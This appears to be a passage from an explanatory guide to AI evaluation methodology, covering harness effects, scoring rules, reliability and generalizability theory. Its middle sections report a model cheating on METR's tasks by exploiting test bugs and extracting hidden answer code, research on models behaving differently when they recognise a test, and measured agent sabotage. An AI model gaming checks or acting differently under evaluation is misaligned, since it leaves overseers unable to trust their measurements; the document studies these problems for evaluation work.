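Good performance can be misleading too. Pacchiardi and colleagues' word-counting classifiers did well on some reasoning benchmarks even though they couldn't reason. An evaluator can test whether an obstacle caused a model's failure by removing the obstacle, for example by spacing out the letters of "strawberry", and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

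### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation of a lower score predicts something different, so an evaluator can test them one at a time.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Fewer lucky guesses | Calculate the score that blind guessing predicts for each format |
| Harder items | Match the size of the numbers and the number of steps, and give both versions to people |
| Broken items | Have someone solve every new item, and check that the marking accepts correct answers |
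| An added demand | Remove the demand from both versions, or test the model on the demand alone |
| Lost invariance | See whether a drop remains after the other checks, and whether it is larger for published items than for unpublished ones of the same kind |

Shojaee and colleagues used human scores to check whether one test was harder than another. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, but people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024. Harder problems therefore probably don't explain the models' lower scores, and the models may have seen the 2024 problems during training.

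Długosz and colleagues had models write a short program for each problem so that a computer could do the arithmetic. Phi-2 had done significantly worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but the difference disappeared when it wrote programs, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic. An evaluator could test the demand of writing out a long answer separately by giving a model the complete solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and asking it to copy out all 1,023 moves.

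Suppose the evaluator gives the invented model all 200 items with new numbers and four new answer options each, and its score falls from 140 to 110. A teacher works through the new items and finds ten with impossible answers, such as 4.5 children. The model had answered eight of the ten originals correctly and got credit for one of the faulty versions. Without those ten items, its scores on the remaining 190 are 132 and 109. The evaluator then repeats both versions but lets the model use a calculator, and the scores become 136 and 126.

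The drop has shrunk from 30 items to 10, with 24 items going from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If each of the 38 changes were equally likely to go either way, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time, so the evidence that the model depends on the original numbers is weak. But if the school's program has no calculator, the school should expect it to solve about 57% of problems like the new ones (109 out of 190), even if arithmetic is the only reason for the lower score.

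## Changing the tools, the scoring rule or the setting

Letting the invented model use a calculator raised its score on the new problems from 109 to 126 out of 190, although the model hadn't changed. The harness matters even more for an *agent*, a system that takes many steps towards a goal, because it determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over between steps. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. An evaluator can credit the score to the model alone only if other reasonable harnesses would give about the same result.

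### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on solving the levels and on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported the model's results in two harnesses.

The *Standard harness* is the same for every developer's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

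| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. Extra reasoning mostly helped in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, so how much reasoning helps Astra depends on the harness.

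OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already offered an explanation for low scores in the Standard harness, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could still see recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

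OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should use the settings in its products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same interface, and because a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but Astra's results fit OpenAI's explanation. Human players could also remember what they had just been thinking, so discarding a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't face.

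The 62.7% score is evidence of how Astra compares with other models when each relies on its own visible notes. The 99.9% score shows what a customer using OpenAI's memory features could expect on games like these. Both scores depend on the memory setup as well as the model, since a long game requires some way to keep track of earlier events.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built tools for individual games, including a maze solver. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human participants had no code interpreter. The same description fits results from the other two harnesses, since those harnesses supply memory.

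Comparing scores without naming the harness can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness.

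### When another harness changes the ranking

Changing the harness can alter comparisons between models, because it doesn't always change every model's score by the same amount. This happened on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares four Anthropic models in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard harness, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own.

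| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 scores highest of the four in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. With only 45 tasks, its drop of about nine points could be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise is far too large to be chance. Correcting the marking then raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, because the original marking had rejected valid answers on some tasks, a problem the SWE-bench audits also found.

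Let Y(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. The claim that model A is better than model B, with no harness named, requires

Y(A, h) > Y(B, h)

for every harness h that the claim covers. An evaluator who has tested both models in only one harness is assuming the rest. The team behind the leaderboard had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones, but they don't know which.

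In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected version with 39 tasks. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. Opus 4.6 therefore leads by 49 points in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by one task when each model runs in its developer's harness.

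The harness also changed how the agents worked. GPT-5.4 read its answers from a rendered figure in 1% of its runs in Codex CLI and 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent. Across models, reading a figure worked well when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code.

Results can differ between harnesses even when the overall scores are equal. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and a third harness, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness can't be cleanly separated. Some of their comparisons also vary the reasoning settings, so some differences aren't due to the harness alone.

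The school can avoid most of this difficulty by testing the tutoring program it would buy. An evaluator making a claim about the model needs results from several harnesses, including one designed for that model, and should report the range.

### What counts as a success

Changing the scoring rule can change a model's score even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose the invented model had a web browser during its test and still got 140 of the 200 items right, but copied 12 of those answers from a published answer key. The score is 70% if the evaluator counts the copied answers as successes, 64% if they count as failures, and about 68% (128 out of 188) if they are left out.

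METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the same choice, with much larger consequences, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports results as a *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

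METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)]),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 on its original tasks. The last two columns of the table use that value, so they are only an illustration of what each estimate would mean.

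| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (95% interval) | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 89% | 25% |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 98% | 62% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Over 99% | About 84% or more |

The three treatments give similar results on short tasks but very different results on long ones. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, measures whether the model will do the work as instructed, though a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on the omitted tasks as on others of the same length, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can pass the checks by any means.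 The resulting figure is hard to interpret in hours, because the human times are for solving the tasks, not for finding a bug in the test.

METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR also suspects that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring rule and the harness can't be considered entirely separately.

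### Moving the measure to other kinds of task

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. In 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer through its screen.

These estimates are rough. Many benchmarks had no measured human times, and some published only an overall score, so METR had to assume the value of β. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, so better tools might have closed some of the gap without improving the model's reasoning. The data are from early 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

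A time horizon makes sense only when tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which isn't true of all tasks. METR found only a weak relationship between the length of a video and models' success at answering questions about it, and the price of freelance programming jobs didn't predict the success of OpenAI's o1 model. METR advises against converting such results into horizons.

Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it with the work of someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and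 almost none of them could be faulty.

### Repeating and disturbing the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured how agents behave when the tasks stay the same but the test conditions change. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the group submitted to the American standards agency, describes more than 500 benchmark runs for an earlier version of the study that covered 14 models.

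The researchers used 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

| What changed | How | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five runs of each task | Agents often succeeded on some runs and failed on others |
| Wording | Five paraphrases of each task | The effect varied greatly between models |
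| Working tools | Tool and login failures, with a probability of 20% | Most models did nearly as well as before |
| Data and tool formats | New names and layouts | Most models did nearly as well as before |

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging over the tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. A model that always solves the same 140 items and always fails the rest would score 1, while a model with a 70% chance on every item would have an underlying consistency of 0.16. With only five runs, the expected result for the second model is about 0.33, because its observed success rates will differ from 70% by chance, so the measure can make an inconsistent agent look somewhat more consistent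 than it is.

The robustness measure has a different weakness. It divides accuracy under the changed conditions by the original accuracy and caps the result at 1, so it misses changes on individual items that cancel out. The invented model would get a perfect 1 for robustness to wording because its score stayed at 140, even though rewording changed its result on 40 items.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues got these results with one harness per benchmark, and they acknowledge that other harnesses could produce different patterns.

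There is some evidence that changing the setting can change an evaluation's findings. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, recent models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than older models' did. But on CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that five OpenAI agents in Codex CLI passed 93% of runs while stating an average confidence of 32.1%. Newer models may therefore judge their own success well in customer service but not when reproducing scientific papers. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* advises evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

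### From a test of the model to its use by people

In all these tests, the agent does the task itself. People often want to know what someone could achieve with the model's help, which also depends on whether that person asks useful questions, spots mistakes and can carry out the advice. In Reynolds's terms, the object of the claim has changed from a model to a person using one.

Developers and governments have worried that language models might help inexperienced people acquire dangerous laboratory skills, partly because models outperform experts on some written tests of biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the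 internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

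Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

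The trial is good evidence that a model's high scores on written tests don't automatically give novices who use it the same skill in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video is better at showing manual techniques. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the trial doesn't show what people could do with newer models or more practice. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

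Results also depend on the users. In a small randomised study of reproducing research papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that experienced data scientists took about 2.1 times as long without an agent as with one. All five participants were co-authors, and the study measured speed but not correctness. Still, these users could recognise when an agent had gone wrong, which the novices in the laboratory often couldn't.

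### When a model recognises the test

Every step from a test to real use assumes that the model will behave in the same way for the same task:

P(behaviour | task, test) = P(behaviour | task, real use).

A model could break this assumption by behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. A larger sample of tasks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model could detect such signs in the added tasks too.

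A model that recognized every test but behaved as usual would still satisfy the equation, so recognition alone does not harm the evaluation. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* separates a model's ability to identify a test from its tendency to act on that knowledge, and argues that developers should work on the tendency. One reader replied to the post that a highly capable system with harmful goals would have a strong reason to behave differently during tests, since evaluators might retrain it. Training such a system to behave the same whether or not it is being tested might then be as hard as giving it acceptable goals.

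*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of being tested altered their safety-related behaviour. The effects differed between models in both size and direction, so an evaluator can't correct for this awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Asking it afterwards doesn't show whether it noticed during the task. Some developers search the model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested, and compare how often these appear in evaluations and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method but cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

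A more direct check is to give the model the same tasks in an artificial setting and in one that closely resembles real use, then compare its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a design that runs test scenarios and tasks from real use through two harnesses, one more realistic than the other. This helps separate clues in the task that the model is being tested from clues in the task's surroundings. If real users bring the same tasks, the clues in those tasks will also appear in real use, so the test can still be representative.

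Homework questions look like test questions wherever they appear. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that school assignments were one of the main things in real conversations that models mistook for evaluations. In its tests of GPT-5.2, the rates at which the model thought it was being evaluated in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional evaluations.

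Suppose the school puts 200 pupils' questions through both a test harness and the tutoring program, set up to look like ordinary lessons. A teacher finds errors in 18 of the harness's explanations and 30 of the program's. Ten questions produce errors in both, so eight go wrong only in the harness and 20 only in the program. If each of these 28 differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The school should therefore plan for an error rate nearer 15% than 9%.

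The model may have recognised the test, but any differences in memory or instructions between the two settings could also explain the gap. To check, the evaluator could add a note to the tutoring program saying that the conversation is a test, and change nothing else. If errors then fell from 30 to about 18, recognition would be a likely explanation.

A more realistic setting can also make a model look better. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the researchers made the environment more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. The result suggests that the original test exaggerated how often the agents would sabotage real work. It doesn't show how much realism contributed, because the researchers changed the nudges at the same time.

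A model might recognise the realistic version as a test too, so the two results could agree but still differ from results in real use. The school can check for this by having the teacher mark a random sample of pupils' conversations from the program's first weeks, using the same rules as before.

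## Estimating how far a score generalises

The earlier tests of the invented model changed one condition at a time and compared two results. An evaluator who reports a score with a margin of error has to combine the effects of several conditions, and should include only those the claim covers. One method for doing this is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s for tests of people.

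They started from the observation that the score behind a decision is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, *Generalizability Theory*, 1981). The school would have been equally happy with 200 other items of the same kind. The *universe score* is the average score over all the conditions that the decision-maker would accept, and the theory estimates how far the observed score is likely to be from it. The steps are to declare the facets, estimate how much each one makes results vary, and calculate the error for the claim.

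### Declaring the facets

The evaluator treats each facet as *random* if the claim extends to untested conditions of the same kind, and as *fixed* if the claim covers only the conditions tested.

Brennan (1992), in a teaching module also called *Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of a writing test in which everyone answers three essay prompts and two raters mark each essay. One investigator wants to know how well people write on prompts of this kind, so both prompts and raters are random. The variance of people's universe scores is 0.25 and the error variance is 0.09. The *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between people, is therefore

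0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

A second investigator would use the same three prompts every time. Some people do better on certain prompts than on others. The first investigator counted this variation as error, but it is now part of what the test measures. This moves 0.05 from the error variance to the universe-score variance, so the coefficient rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88, even though the essays and marks are the same. The second investigator has a more precise result but can't conclude anything about other prompts.

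*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random facets because they stand for larger sets, and the two task types as fixed because every version of the exam will include the same two. The choice between random and fixed depends on the decision the scores will inform. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that if someone ranks models by their average over six benchmarks and expects the ranking to hold on others, anything that changes a model's rank from one benchmark to another counts as error.

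A fixed facet may still have several conditions, and averaging over them can hide important differences. Shavelson and Webb describe a study that observed teachers in reading and mathematics lessons and averaged the two, although teachers behave quite differently in them. A school principal might want the average, but other users would want both results. Averaging over the calculator conditions has the same problem. On the 190 problems with new numbers, the invented model scored 57% without a calculator and 66% with one, so the average of 62% is too high for one version of the tutoring program and too low for the other.

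### Estimating the variance components

A *variance component* is the part of the variation in results that comes from one facet or an interaction of facets. The evaluator estimates these components by running a generalizability study (*G study*), preferably a *crossed* one, in which every item appears in every wording.

Suppose the evaluator rewrites the 200 items in ten styles, such as terse, chatty and formal. The marking now accepts a number as well as a letter, so there are fewer flips than before. The model answers each of the 2,000 prompts once, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages 70%.

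The average effects of the items and styles don't explain all the variation. A chatty style may help on one item and hurt on another, and the model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. To estimate this residual variance, the evaluator subtracts the average item and style effects from the results and calculates the variance of what is left. Suppose it is 0.05.

The ten styles also have different scores, with a variance of 0.00115, or a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. The residual alone would produce a variance of 0.05/200 = 0.00025 between scores on 200 items, even if no style were easier overall. The component for wordings is therefore

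0.00115 − 0.00025 = 0.0009.

The square root of 0.0009 is 0.03, so the true standard deviation between styles is three percentage points. Similarly, the items' success rates over the ten styles have a variance of 0.165. The residual accounts for 0.05/10 = 0.005 of that, which leaves 0.16.

The three components add up to about 0.21, which matches the variance of a result that is right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Most of the variation comes from the items, because some are much harder for the model than others.

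### Calculating the error for a claim

The evaluator can now calculate the margin for any test that uses similar items and wordings. Brennan's rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions it is averaged over. With n_i items and n_w wordings, the *standard error* (SE), the typical distance between the observed score and the universe score, is given by

SE² = σ²_i / n_i + σ²_w / n_w + σ²_r / (n_i n_w),

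where σ²_i is the component for items, σ²_w the component for wordings and σ²_r the residual. If a facet is fixed, the variation that comes only from that facet drops out. The table applies this to the original test, with 200 items in one wording.

| What the claim covers | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These items, in this wording, on this run | Nothing varies | 0 |
| These items, in this wording, on any run | At most √(0.05/200) | At most 1.6 points |
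| All such items, in this wording | √(0.16/200 + 0.05/200) | 3.2 points |
| All such items, in all such wordings | √(0.16/200 + 0.0009/1 + 0.05/200) | 4.4 points |

The first row is the narrowest claim on the original list, and its error is zero only because it doesn't generalise at all. Brennan says that treating every facet as fixed is nonsensical in a theory of measurement, because no procedure is perfectly precise.

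If a claim covers only these items in this wording, its only error is run-to-run noise. The table gives an upper limit for this noise because the residual of 0.05 also includes the effects of particular wordings on particular items, and one run of each prompt can't separate the two. Repeated runs can separate them if the model generates a new response each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study in which 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first identical because the software had returned stored copies of earlier responses. Analysing those copies would have given a noise estimate of zero.

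The third row matches the margin of about six points given earlier, since a 95% margin is roughly twice the standard error. If the school wants to make a claim about all wordings of this kind, the margin is nearly nine points.

### More items or more wordings

The same formula can be used to plan a better test. Psychometricians call this planning stage a *D study*, for "decision". All the designs in the table are meant to support the broadest claim above, which covers all such items in all such wordings.

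| Design | Prompts | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items in one wording | 200 | 0.0008 + 0.0009 + 0.00025 = 0.00195 | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 items in one wording | 2,000 | 0.00008 + 0.0009 + 0.000025 = 0.001005 | 3.2 points |
| 200 items, each in ten wordings | 2,000 | 0.0008 + 0.00009 + 0.000025 = 0.000915 | 3.0 points |
| 200 items, each in its own randomly drawn wording | 200 | (0.16 + 0.0009 + 0.05)/200 = 0.00105 | 3.2 points |

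Writing 1,800 new items takes far more work than rewording 200, but it reduces the standard error slightly less. With a single wording, the standard error cannot fall below three points however many items there are, because the wording variance stays at 0.0009.

The last design gives each item a style drawn at random from a large set, so the effects of style tend to cancel out over the 200 items. It needs the fewest prompts of any of the designs, no more than the original test, and is as precise as using 2,000 items in one wording.

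Because this design uses only one wording per item, it can't show how much wording matters. An evaluator can use it to estimate an average with fewer resources, but needs a crossed study to learn about the effects of wording.

### When the extra facet is a judge

Comparisons between models have a smaller error than a single model's score, because anything that affects all the models equally cancels out. The remaining error comes from interactions, such as one wording suiting one model better than another. In Brennan's example, the standard error is 0.35 for a person's score and 0.30 for that person's standing relative to others.

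Anand studied an interaction of this kind on benchmarks where a language model grades other models' answers. The study had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), nine judges and three repeats of each judgment. Part of the error comes from judges favouring different systems. If σ²_s is the variance of the systems' universe scores and σ²_sj is the interaction between systems and judges, then with one judge and an unlimited number of items the generalizability coefficient approaches

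σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj).

This formula doesn't include the number of items, so adding items doesn't raise the limit, just as it didn't solve the problem of the invented model's single wording. For questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, the limit was 0.600, below the conventional standard of 0.8. On that estimate, disagreement between judges about particular systems is two-thirds as large as the real differences between systems.

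The limit depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With only the six current models, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.798, and the limits for the other three question sets exceeded 0.8. Anand admits that the wider panel favours the paper's argument, and treats the result from the six as the main one. This seems right, since few people would choose a judge they knew to be weak.

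The scoring method mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of grading each one, the limit rose to 0.986 in a test with 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Answer order is therefore another facet, and the evaluator should run each comparison in both orders.

These coefficients also depend on which systems took part. With the same judges, the coefficient would be lower for ten nearly equal models than for a mixture of weak and strong ones, because the real differences between the models would be smaller. The standard error doesn't depend on the mix of models in this way, so it is usually more useful for reporting one model's score.

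### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST published guidance on part of this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the terms used above, the items are fixed in the first case and random in the second.

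The two estimates are often nearly the same, but their margins of error differ. Evaluators commonly calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For the invented model this gives √0.21 / √200, or 3.2 points. That is correct for generalized accuracy in one wording, but at least twice as large as it should be for benchmark accuracy, because the noise contributes at most 1.6 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on this set of questions, but the data don't establish that it would be better on another set.

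Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. They compared the common formula with two other methods. One also works from averages but uses several runs of each question to separate noise from differences between questions. The other is a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that estimates the effects of the models and the questions together. A simple version is

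log[p / (1 − p)] = a + d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the ability of the AI model and d is the easiness of the question. The regression is "mixed" because it has both fixed effects, here the abilities of the particular AI models, and random ones, here the questions. It is a close relative of item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions.

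The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a 70% chance on an average question and another has 95%. On a question one unit harder, the first model's chance falls by 24 percentage points, to about 46%, while the second's falls by only eight, to about 87%. The variance components in the worked example can't represent this difference, so components estimated for a model that scores 70% may be quite wrong for one that scores 95%.

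On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The common formula gave the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve. Keller and colleagues recommend the mixed model partly because it offers some ways to check these assumptions, and they found that it gave correct estimates in simulations where the assumptions held.

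The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs, which an average score hides. A group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on each table question were more consistent from run to run than results on each logic question, but success varied more between table questions. New questions should therefore improve precision more on the table task than on the logic task, where repeated runs remove more of the error. For the invented model, even unlimited runs and wordings of the same 200 items would leave a standard error of 2.8 points (√(0.16/200)).

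On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that the questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

Generalized accuracy is still fairly narrow. It supports the second claim on the original list, that the model would correctly answer about 70% of new items written to the same rules. It doesn't cover other wordings, formats or harnesses unless the evaluator varies those too and adds them to the regression.

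### Items that nobody drew at random

The formulas assume that the tested items are a random sample of all the items the claim covers, but benchmark authors almost never draw one. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test-makers nearly always choose items by expert judgment, and that nobody can sample at random from a population that can't be listed even in principle. For example, no list of all possible school mathematics questions exists.

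Shavelson and Webb answer with *exchangeability*, a concept from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Roughly, an evaluator can treat items as random if untested ones could replace them without making a systematic difference. This standard is reasonable and much easier to meet than true random sampling, but whether the items meet it is a judgment that the results alone can't confirm. Two hundred problems with numbers below 1,000 might be exchangeable with other problems of that kind but not with the one about 48,315 bricks. The standard error would be 3.2 points in either case, which is right for problems with numbers below 1,000 but could be far too small for a set that includes large numbers.

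The school can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a list of the questions its pupils ask and drawing test items from it at random. The sample would then represent the questions on the list, though next year's pupils may ask different ones.

### Components estimated from too few conditions

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalisability theory. They report simulations by Philip Smith in which stable estimates for a facet needed at least eight conditions of that facet. When the facet is wording, studies of AI models often have only two or three conditions.

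Suppose an evaluator tests three wordings and estimates that their scores have a standard deviation of three points. If wording effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points, even if each score is free of other errors. With the same estimate from ten wordings, it runs from about 2 to 5.5 points. Adding items makes each wording's score more precise, but the evaluator still has a sample of only three wordings.

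With two wordings, the estimated variance due to wording can even be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. In the earlier test, the model scored 140 in both wordings although 40 items flipped. The variance between the two scores was zero, but that many flips would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.0005 by chance. Subtracting this chance variance from zero gives an estimate of −0.0005. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, but an evaluator who then reported that wording has no effect would be relying on two scores that happened to match.

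*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of AI models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, with complete results for five models. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variation, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often looked less safe on another. The paper recalculated the generalizability coefficient in three ways and got 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37. The intervals ran from zero to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.89 respectively, so the study was too small to establish whether its ranking of the models is worthless or quite reliable.

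More ambitious claims can rest on even fewer conditions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of commonly used prompting strategies: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates document retrieval. It argues that the choice of prompt explains little of the variation in its results. It calculates intervals for its reliability coefficients from the uncertainty in the components, which is better than reporting a single figure. But three families can't show much about how widely other strategies would differ, and they may share features that less common strategies lack.

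### Facets that nobody varied

The method can't estimate the effect of a facet that stayed the same throughout the study. All 2,000 of the invented model's results came from one harness. If that harness raised every score by ten points, the scores would still vary across items and wordings in the same way, so we couldn't detect the increase from the data.

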